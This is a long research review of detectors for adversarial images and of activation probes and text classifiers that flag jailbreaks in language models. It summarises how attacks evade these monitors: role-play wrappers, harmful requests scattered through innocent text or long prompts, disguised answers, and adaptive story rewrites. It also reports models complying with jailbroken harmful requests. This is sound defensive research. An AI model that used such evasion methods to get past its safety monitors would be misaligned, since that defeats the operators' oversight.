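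The ten did not include the three detectors described above, two of which appeared later, but the creators of those three ran their own tests. Ma and colleagues reported that an attack aimed at their detector failed at least 95.7% of the time. Xu, Evans and Qi found that an attacker who knew how their MNIST detector worked succeeded on 68% of images with unlimited changes, but on only 1% when no pixel could change by more than 30% of the full brightness range. But a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack may exist.

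A detector can fail even when the attacker doesn't know about it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the intrinsic-dimensionality measure was ineffective on adversarial images made with a different network. When Yun and colleagues reran that detector on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 0.563 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, even though the training data included those attacks. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.992 against the one-step attack but 0.588 against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

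### A good detector implies a good classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between rejecting a suspicious image and working out what it originally showed is smaller than it seems.

A classifier that can also reject images is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives that same label or rejects the image. Requiring a correct label on x rules out a classifier that rejects everything.

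We can use D to build a classifier C that never rejects. Given a possibly altered image x̂, C first runs D. If D gives a label, C gives the same one. If D rejects x̂, C searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts and gives the label D gives that image, or guesses if there is none.

Now take any x on which D is robust at distance ε, and let an attacker turn it into some x̂ that is at most ε/2 away. If D labels x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts it. The search might return another image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

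d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

D must therefore either reject x′ or label it y. Since the search returns only accepted images, the label is y and C is right.

So if D is robust at ε on an image, C is correct everywhere within ε/2 of that image. This proves that C's worst-case error at ε/2, averaged over all images, is no higher than D's at ε.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can notice up to two flipped copies but correct only one. Tramèr also proved that, conversely, we can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject some unaltered images.

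The proof can be used to check published claims. If a detector's tests found the worst attacks, its worst-case accuracy is at least 100% minus its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate. One detector for CIFAR-10 had 20% false alarms, 19% misses and 5% ordinary errors, which leaves 56%. The proof implies that this detector could be turned into a classifier with at least 56% accuracy against changes half as large, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy against changes of that size. The adaptive attacks that the detector's creators tested it against were therefore probably too weak.

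Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available at the time. Those 12 included all three detectors described above.

| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε in the detector's tests | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 (straight-line) | At least 99% | 72% |
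| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (largest single change) | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (straight-line) | At least 67% | 54% |

Either these papers contain unreported breakthroughs in robust classification, or their tests missed stronger attacks. Tramèr considers the second more likely because most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks. Results backed by mathematical proof instead of attempted attacks fit the theorem closely. The best provable detector was 37% accurate at a distance of 8/255, and the best provable classifier was 39% accurate at half that distance, 4/255.

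The weak point in this argument is that C's search is intractable for a deep network, so a good detector doesn't give anyone a usable classifier. If huge amounts of computation when classifying an image could provide robustness that no practical classifier has, the detector papers might still be right. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data rather than computation. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can reach 100% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but its accuracy on new images remains far lower. C needs no more training data than D does.

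The theorem treats D as a black box, so it applies equally to detectors that read hidden layers and to checks on outputs, and gives no reason to prefer either.

The theorem also covers only worst-case changes within a fixed distance, and the distance measure has to obey the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjoining pixels covered, doesn't obey it. A printed photo of a phone's owner isn't a small change to another image, and a jailbreak can be any text. The theorem doesn't rule out useful detectors for those inputs, or for adversarial images made by someone who doesn't know about the detector.

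### Detectors since 2025

More recent detectors also do well in initial tests and worse against adaptive attackers, though their creators now tend to report both results.

Yun and colleagues turned their finding about abrupt shifts into a detector. Small networks, trained only on ordinary images, reconstruct the earlier layers' features from the final ones. Large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. A second score measures how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed, so the detector combines hidden layers with an output-level check. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was above 0.99 for the one-step attack and AutoAttack.

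Then they tested an attacker who knew the detector and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the system flagged or correctly classified only 21% to 23% of the attacked images. Replacing the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one raised this to 93%. Much of that protection probably came from the classifier, because the same replacement raised the score of BEYOND, an older detector, from 19% to 93% at a 25% false-alarm rate.

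Yun and colleagues also found that a threshold set on one kind of ordinary image could flag far too many images of another kind. Resetting the threshold with ordinary images from the new source brought false alarms back to about 5%.

In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) studied vision-language models like CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short descriptions. Their detector compares the image with a broader set of general descriptions that aren't the class names. It summarises the similarities, and how they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred, in 43 numbers. A small trained network then uses them to classify the image as adversarial or not.

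They also tested the simplest output-level check, the probability of the top class. The new detector had the higher AUROC in 39 of 45 combinations of dataset, network and attack. Its largest leads were on STL-10, a set of everyday photos, where it scored 0.982 in one Carlini–Wagner test, against 0.626 for the probability alone. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that such scores, which take little compute, can miss adversarial images that the classifier confidently mislabels.

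The six exceptions were all on Tiny-ImageNet, which has many more classes. In one of them, plain confidence scored 0.995 and the trained detector 0.917. The comparison also favours the detector because in each test it had trained on images from the same attack. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it on one attack and tested it on four others, its AUROC was still high, ranging from 0.90 to 0.998.

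Attackers who took the detector into account reduced its average AUROC to 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. In the same tests, a Mahalanobis detector on CLIP's embeddings scored 0.693 and 0.732, and intrinsic dimensionality scored 0.656 and 0.648. All are better than guessing, but a border gate or a content filter could hardly rely on them. The new detector also took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for the confidence check, because it runs the image encoder four times.

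Face recognition poses an additional problem. Kilany and Mahfouz, in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, describe face verification as judging how similar two face images are, so a face matcher has no fixed list of classes. The Mahalanobis detector needs many training images of every class to locate that class's centre, but a phone or a passport may supply only one or a few photos of a person who was probably not in the network's training data. Attackers' aims also vary. An attacker impersonating someone needs an embedding close to that person's, while one avoiding recognition only needs to get far enough from their own.

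An image can also carry a jailbreak without faint pixel changes, for example as a picture of written text. *HiddenDetect* (2025) compared such inputs with harmless ones in a LLaVA model built on Vicuna-7B, measuring how strongly the hidden state at each layer pointed towards refusal. The two groups overlapped in the early layers and were farthest apart in layers 22 to 24. In the final layer, the hidden states for many malicious inputs pointed less towards refusal than those for harmless inputs.

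## Do a language model's hidden states reveal a jailbreak that it goes along with?

When a jailbreak works, the model answers a request it should have refused, so a safety system that relies on refusals misses the jailbreak. Probes on the model's hidden states can still catch many jailbreaks that resemble their training examples. But they often miss unfamiliar harmful prompts, and many of them also flag harmless requests that sound like attacks.

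### Before the model writes a word

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. During this stage, called prefill, a probe can score any token's vector at any layer. If the score is high enough, the operator can block the request before the answer begins.

Someone building a probe has to choose which tokens' vectors to use. Most academic jailbreak probes use only the vector of the prompt's last token. In most language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's vector is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt. The model also uses that vector to predict the first word of its answer.

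In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues compared this with averaging over all the tokens. On a set of disguised sexual prompts, averaging gave an accuracy of 33%, about 60 percentage points lower. They think averaging dilutes the evidence near the end of the prompt. But dilution alone can't explain 33%, because about half of that test set seems to be harmless, so a detector that missed every attack would still score about 50%.

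Researchers also disagree about which layers to read. Liu and colleagues found harmful prompts easy to separate from harmless ones in layers roughly 50% to 70% of the way through the network. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, found the largest differences in the third and fourth layers.

Lin and colleagues also question whether hidden states are the best place to look. Within each layer, many models multiply numbers called context features by others called gating features. If a context feature is 5 and its gate is 0.01, only 0.05 gets through. They compared the 200 hidden-state values that looked most useful for detection with the top 200 context features and the top 200 gating features. The averages for harmless and harmful prompts never differed by more than one standard deviation in the hidden-state values, but they did in many of the context and gating features.

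Their detector uses those features and trains only on ordinary prompts and plainly worded harmful ones. It still beat the next-best method by at least 10% in average accuracy on three kinds of jailbreak. However, they did use some jailbreak prompts, from a method called AutoDAN, to help choose the layer.

### Jailbreaks that get past refusal

A jailbreak could succeed because the model's features contain no sign of harm, or because they contain one that doesn't affect the answer. Liu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) argue for the second explanation. Their most direct evidence comes from wrappers, text that presents a harmful request as fiction or role play. The wrappers reduced the models' refusals by 41% but the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%.

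Their main detector, Sentinel, is a small neural network trained on the last-token vectors from five to eight layers. To choose the layers, they trained a probe on each one and picked those whose probes responded differently to various wrappers. The harmful training examples were 1,000 captions of explicit images from the web, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of pleasant scenes at home. The study covers seven models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, but the main accuracy results cover only the six smaller ones.

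The table gives the share of harmful prompts missed, in percent, for three of those models.

| Test set | Model | Asking the model | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 11.5 |
| SneakyPrompt | Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 11.5 |
| SneakyPrompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.0 | 7.5 |
| I2P | Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3 | 24.0 |
| I2P | Qwen3-8B | 86.7 | 5.7 |
| I2P | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3 | 7.0 |
| MMA | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0 | 12.9 |
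| MMA | Qwen3-8B | 23.7 | 0.9 |
| MMA | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 7.5 |

For the baseline in these tests, Liu and colleagues asked each model to score the prompt's safety from 0 to 100 and counted anything below 50 as harmful. Their abstract says that Sentinel halves the misses of "generation-level refusal", but this baseline doesn't measure refusal. A model might refuse a request that it would rate as safe, or comply with one that it would rate as dangerous.

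The test prompts are also an odd choice for this question. All three sets come from research on image generators, so most of the prompts describe pictures and don't ask a chatbot for anything it might refuse. The harmless prompts must have been easy too, because neither Sentinel nor the questioned models flagged any of them.

A fourth set, Labelled, mixes tweets, harmful requests and synthetic text. Sentinel was about 84% accurate on it, but flagging every item would have given almost the same accuracy, because the reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the items were harmful. They also imply that Sentinel flagged 91% to 100% of the harmless items, depending on the model.

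The most direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from a test on 5,000 jailbreak prompts. Sentinel was 91% accurate, compared with 67% to 72% for three earlier detectors that use a model's internals, including HiddenDetect. But the paper also gives 91% as the share of these prompts that the probes flagged as unsafe, so the accuracy figure seems to be little evidence about false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew every detail of the detector. This attacker always evaded a version that read a single layer, and evaded the full version in up to 58% of attempts. Combining layers evidently made evasion harder, but didn't make it rare. In the paper's introduction, they claim more than 94% accuracy under such attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure.

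Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts formed separate groups in the internal features of eight models (*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*). These included models with no safety training, one whose ability to refuse had been removed, and one with a different architecture. They caution that a layer can separate the groups without causing the jailbreak. Because the groups also separated in models that never learned to refuse, some of the separation may reflect the form of jailbreak prompts, which tend to be longer and more elaborate than ordinary requests.

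### When the harmful prompts come from somewhere else

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against these probes. For each of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 4 billion to 72 billion weights, they trained a support vector machine on the last token's vector in the last layer. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

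Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same sources. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on three unfamiliar collections, two of harmful prompts (HarmBench and AdvBench) and one of harmless prompts (Dolly). The table gives results for three of the models, in percent.

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy on familiar sources | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged |
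|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 7.5 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.2 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

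Across all seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts. Spoof probes had the same problem with unfamiliar cameras, but it was less severe. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain the misses, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

Grammar may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most Alpaca prompts are commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy." A probe can separate the two by labeling questions harmful and commands harmless. HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands, so such a probe would label most of their prompts harmless.

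Wang and colleagues tried to improve detection by reading a middle layer instead of the last one, which helped slightly for two of three models and worsened results for the third. They also tried probing a model before its safety training, which worked about as well as probing the finished model.

### From a bomb to bread

Three experiments by Wang and colleagues examine what the probes had learned. In the first, they replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only word counts. It starts from the overall odds that a prompt is harmful and adjusts them for every word:

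log-odds = log [P(harmful) / P(harmless)] + Σ_w n_w log [P(w | harmful) / P(w | harmless)]

Here n_w is the number of times the word w occurs in the prompt. If "bomb" is ten times as common in harmful training prompts as in harmless ones, each occurrence multiplies the estimated odds that the prompt is harmful by ten. The classifier ignores grammar and word order, except in versions that count pairs or triples of neighbouring words. Its accuracy on prompts from familiar sources was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%.

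The usual test is therefore too easy to show whether a detector captures meaning or only counts words. The probes may also rely on word counts, but this doesn't prove that they do.

The second experiment changed the meaning of harmful prompts but kept their form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words with harmless ones that looked or sounded similar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. The similarity requirement made some of them strange, and "a bread" isn't even grammatical, but awkward phrasing doesn't make a prompt dangerous.

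In the third experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing their form. The bread question, for example, might become a request to describe how people bake a loaf at home. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of the paraphrases as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned to recognise the phrasing of the harmful prompts.

That conclusion fits the results, but the experiment paraphrased only harmless text. In the earlier test, probes trained on other harmful prompts classified most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections as harmless, so these probes might do the same with almost anything phrased in an unfamiliar way. The probes weren't detecting harm under either explanation, but paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have tested the second one.

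In a related test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. These prompts use alarming words in innocent ways, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The output-level check was far better than the probe here, the reverse of the usual result with morphed faces. This doesn't show that asking would catch jailbreaks, because AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly direct requests with no wrapper to hide the harm. But the models clearly could distinguish these prompts, so the probes failed because of what they had learned.

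### New ways of jailbreaking

Most probe studies label whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model went along with it. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) instead trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They used 35 jailbreak methods and 300 harmful requests to make 10,800 attempts, ran them on five models, and had another model judge whether each answer fulfilled the request.

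The probes used the model's hidden state at the prompt's last token, before it answered. When the training data included every jailbreak method, they predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed with more than 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model's hidden state before it answers contains some evidence about whether it will comply.

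Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful jailbreak methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Accuracy was consistently above 70% only for Ministral-8B, which had little safety training.

Even these figures may overstate how well the probes work. On Llama-3.2-3B, no jailbreak method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would be at least 86% accurate, while the probes averaged 55% to 64% accuracy. This comparison assumes that the researchers tested the probes on all 300 attempts for each method, as the sample sizes suggest.

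The features that the probes found affect whether jailbreaks succeed. When Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' activations in the direction that a small neural-network probe associated with failed jailbreaks, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. Different jailbreaks may work through different features, so a probe that detects a cause of one method's success could still miss another method.

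### What the last token leaves out

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested the choice of token more directly. The probes had been trained on plainly worded harmful and harmless prompts. Doda took harmful requests that were not in the training data and wrapped them in jailbreak templates, changing only the text around each request. The table gives the percentage of prompts flagged.

| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts | Plain harmful requests | The same requests in jailbreak wrappers |
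|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.0 | 95.0 | 72.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.5 | 94.6 | 86.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | 36.0 | 95.0 | 63.6 |

A lower threshold would catch more of the wrapped requests but would also flag more harmless prompts. Making the probes 16 times wider barely helped two of the models and lowered detection on OLMo3 to 55.7%.

Doda then ran the same probes on earlier tokens. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, software could locate the original request inside the wrapper. In all 279, the probe gave a high score at the request, but the score had dropped below the threshold by the last token.

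Using the highest score anywhere in the prompt caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in XSTest. A high score at some earlier token is therefore weak evidence of harm, including in those 279 cases.

Another approach is to look at how the vectors change over the course of the prompt. Doda compressed each token's vector to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Such a model describes a sequence as a series of jumps between a few unobserved conditions, in this case two. If z₁ to z_T are the compressed vectors, the score is

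s = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

A positive score means the sequence looks more like the harmful training prompts. Dividing by the number of tokens T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because they are long. This method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts.

Those results are much better, but the jailbreaks were long and elaborate, while XSTest prompts are short questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting the jailbreak wrapper or the difference in length. Doda calls the method a diagnostic and recommends further tests that control for length. It would also be useful to test harmless requests inside the same wrappers.

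### More data, more tokens

The training data probably explain much of Wang and colleagues' worst result. Their probes used at most 500 prompts from each dataset and read one token. Doda's probes also read only one token, the last, but caught at least 99% of AdvBench and 96% of HarmBench in plain form, the two collections on which Wang and colleagues' probes failed. Reading a single token therefore can't explain the difference.

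A wider test supports this. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes on all but one of 13 datasets, which included jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, and tested them on the one left out, using up to 2,000 prompts per dataset. On HarmBench, a last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81, meaning it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 81% of the time.

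They also improved the reading with little extra compute. They added a short instruction after the user's prompt, asking the model to classify the prompt, and took the reading at the last token of that instruction. The model's reply to the user stayed the same. This method raised the HarmBench figure to 0.91 and the average across datasets by up to 0.04. It also helped probes that combine many tokens.

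Asking the model to sort prompts into "malicious" and "benign" improved the ranking no more than asking it to sort them into "A" and "B" without explaining what the letters meant. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harm itself.

Training on varied data narrows the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data but doesn't close it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examined classifiers that depend on quirks of a particular dataset, such as the formatting of a collection of emails. According to David and Fomin, it found that AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training, and that such quirks didn't cause the gap.

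Doda's probes missed some wrapped requests partly because they read only one token, since the trajectory method recovered at least nine in ten of them. Kirch and colleagues also read only the last token, which may have contributed to the failures on new jailbreak methods. A shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation for those failures, since the study included 10,800 attempts.

### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

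False alarms are harder to blame on small datasets or a single token. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, built a score that uses every token and has almost nothing to train. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token at each point in the prompt. They took the vectors from a middle layer, converted them into next-token probabilities with the model's own output step, and calculated the entropy:

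H = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token and is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

The score is the share of steps on which entropy moves in a chosen direction. If entropy goes from 5.0 to 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and then 3.0, it falls on three of four steps, so the score for the downward direction is 0.75. The direction, chosen for each model using held-out data, was downward for Llama and Qwen and upward for Gemma.

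At a layer about 69% of the way through each model, the average AUROC against two collections of ordinary harmless prompts was 0.941 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 for Gemma-7B. At the last layer, it was 0.929 for Qwen but only 0.567 for Gemma, so the advantage of using the earlier layer was small for Qwen and large for Gemma.

Then Nikolenko and colleagues switched to harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which were written to resemble harmful requests in style. The average AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. All three are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is built, not whether it is harmful. They didn't check whether any model complied, so the study can't show that the score detects successful jailbreaks.

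Some probes detect more than vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on 450 XSTest prompts, using the average hidden state over the last eight tokens. XSTest pairs harmless and harmful prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Each test used kinds of prompt that were absent from the probe's training data. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

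The advantage shrank on OR-Bench, a prompt collection by other researchers, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts but also 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so a test whose harmless prompts were all of this kind would have made them look very reliable.

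Thresholds didn't transfer between datasets either. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

The probes transferred much better to related models than to a different dataset. Tsatsos trained them on four models that had not yet received chat training, then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. On XSTest, AUROC changed by no more than 0.03. Switching from XSTest to OR-Bench with the same model lowered AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24.

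## Do probes catch attacks that text classifiers miss?

Probes and text classifiers each catch some attacks that the other misses. The best evidence comes from two January 2026 studies, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind. In both, a probe came fairly close to matching a text classifier that costs thousands of times more to run, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

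### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Most of the jailbreak probes described so far judge only the prompt. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) monitors both the prompt and the answer so far for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used separate text classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt.

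The new probe produces a score after every token, so the operator can stop an answer partway through. At token t, it joins the hidden states from all of the model's layers into one long vector ψ_t, computes a weighted sum, and averages the results over the latest 16 tokens:

z_t = w·ψ_t + b

z̄_t = (1/16) (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15})

If one token scores 12 by accident and its 15 neighbours score −2, the average is about −1.1, which doesn't trigger an alarm. In deployment, a running average that gives older scores less weight replaces the 16-token window, because it requires storing only one number.

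Training such a probe raises a problem with labels. Each training exchange has one label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. If every token counted equally, training would push up the scores of harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the cross-entropy loss at each position by

a_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. The weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%, so training barely penalizes the probe for its low scores on the harmless opening. If a harmless exchange had the same three scores, nearly all the weight would fall on the 3, which is a false alarm, and training would push that score down.

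The averaging and the weighting each improved the probe, and combining them worked best. Reading every layer also worked better than reading a selection, so there is no need to decide which layer contains the evidence.

### The same 7,000 exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4. They compared it with two text classifiers, one fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had tried to obtain weapons information. The training data included no exchanges from these red-teamers. The researchers set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

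The probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the Haiku classifier. With the probe in place, about 1.4% of the 7,000 attacks succeeded, or roughly 100. The probe may have missed more attacks than that, because an attempt that got no harmful answer counts as a failed attack even if the probe didn't flag it.

The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, even though the probe had learned from another text classifier's scores and might have been expected to copy that classifier's mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 study, had already reported that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated.

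Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, substantially lower than either alone. Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku one helped much less. The researchers chose the mixing weight for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the test, which favours the combinations. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and Haiku, so choosing the weight this way probably had little effect on the result.

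The test has two other important weaknesses. It used a fixed collection of exchanges, none of which the attackers had designed to evade this probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, and setting its threshold on general conversations doesn't show how often it would interrupt a chemist's legitimate work.

It is also unclear how much of the probe's contribution comes from access to the attacked model's internals. Sonnet 4 is larger than Haiku 4.5, so its features may just be better. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared single-layer probes with text classifiers of several sizes from one model family. On prompts about biological weapons, the better probes performed better than a classifier that needed about 2% as much computation as the monitored model, but worse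 than one that needed about 9%. A fully fine-tuned classifier as large as the monitored model did much better than any probe. Retraining only the monitored model's last layer worked about as well as using a classifier a quarter of its size.

If compute isn't a constraint, a large text classifier is probably the better single detector. The probe's main strengths are that it adds almost no compute and makes different mistakes from the classifier.

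### A few harmful lines in 900,000 tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a request for help with a cyberattack may sit between entire codebases. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on long ones. The results depended heavily on pooling, the rule that turns the scores for individual tokens into one score for the whole prompt.

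Mean pooling averages the token scores:

s = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ

If 100 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −2, the average is −1.9992, compared with −2 for a prompt with no attack.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to count more heavily:

s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·hⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·hᵢ)

The vectors q and v are learned. If q·h is 8 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the others, each harmful token gets 2,981 times the weight of any other token. In a 2,000-token prompt, the 100 harmful tokens get 99% of the total weight, and the score is almost 5. In the 900,000-token prompt, they get only 25%, and the score is about −0.3. A probe can therefore appear to work well on short prompts and fail on long ones.

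Maximum pooling keeps only the highest token score, s = maxⱼ v·hⱼ, so the score stays at 5 however long the prompt is. But longer prompts are more likely to cause false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one such token.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. The probe is nonlinear, because a small neural network first transforms each hidden state, and ten sets of q and v each contribute to the score. The table gives error rates on long prompts, in percent.

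| Pooling method | Attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Maximum | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Maximum, with twice as many sets of weights | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Highest ten-token average (selected probe) | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Training on long prompts fixed attention pooling too, but training then took 22 times as much compute. An automated search through about 2,500 probe designs also produced forms of maximum pooling, although it started from an attention probe.

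Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' method of taking the highest running average did less well here. It missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. A pooling rule that works well on one company's traffic may therefore do poorly on another's.

### The probe against Gemini 2.5 Flash

Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash both as the text classifier and as the model the probes monitored. The probe was trained on 3,175 labelled prompts, while the Flash classifier had only instructions and no training for this task. Anthropic's text classifier, a fine-tuned Haiku, was a tougher comparison in that respect.

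| Test set | Selected probe (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short, direct requests | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Requests inside long prompts | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Adaptive red-teaming | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2 | 0.7 |
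| Single questions about security | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Conversations about security | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| **Overall weighted error** | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The probe and Flash each catch attacks that the other misses. On the known jailbreaks, Flash missed 8.7% and the probe missed 2.4%. Even if Flash missed every prompt that the probe missed, 6.3% of these jailbreaks got past Flash but not the probe. By the same arithmetic, at least 21.8% of the adaptive red-teaming prompts got past the probe but not Flash.

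The difference may come from how much of the original request's wording each attack keeps. The known jailbreaks apply standard transformations to a harmful request, such as adding text to the end. For the adaptive set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a natural part of a story. A probe that looks for the most suspicious ten tokens could find a request surrounded by other text but miss one that has been completely reworded. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that probes can rely on phrasing.

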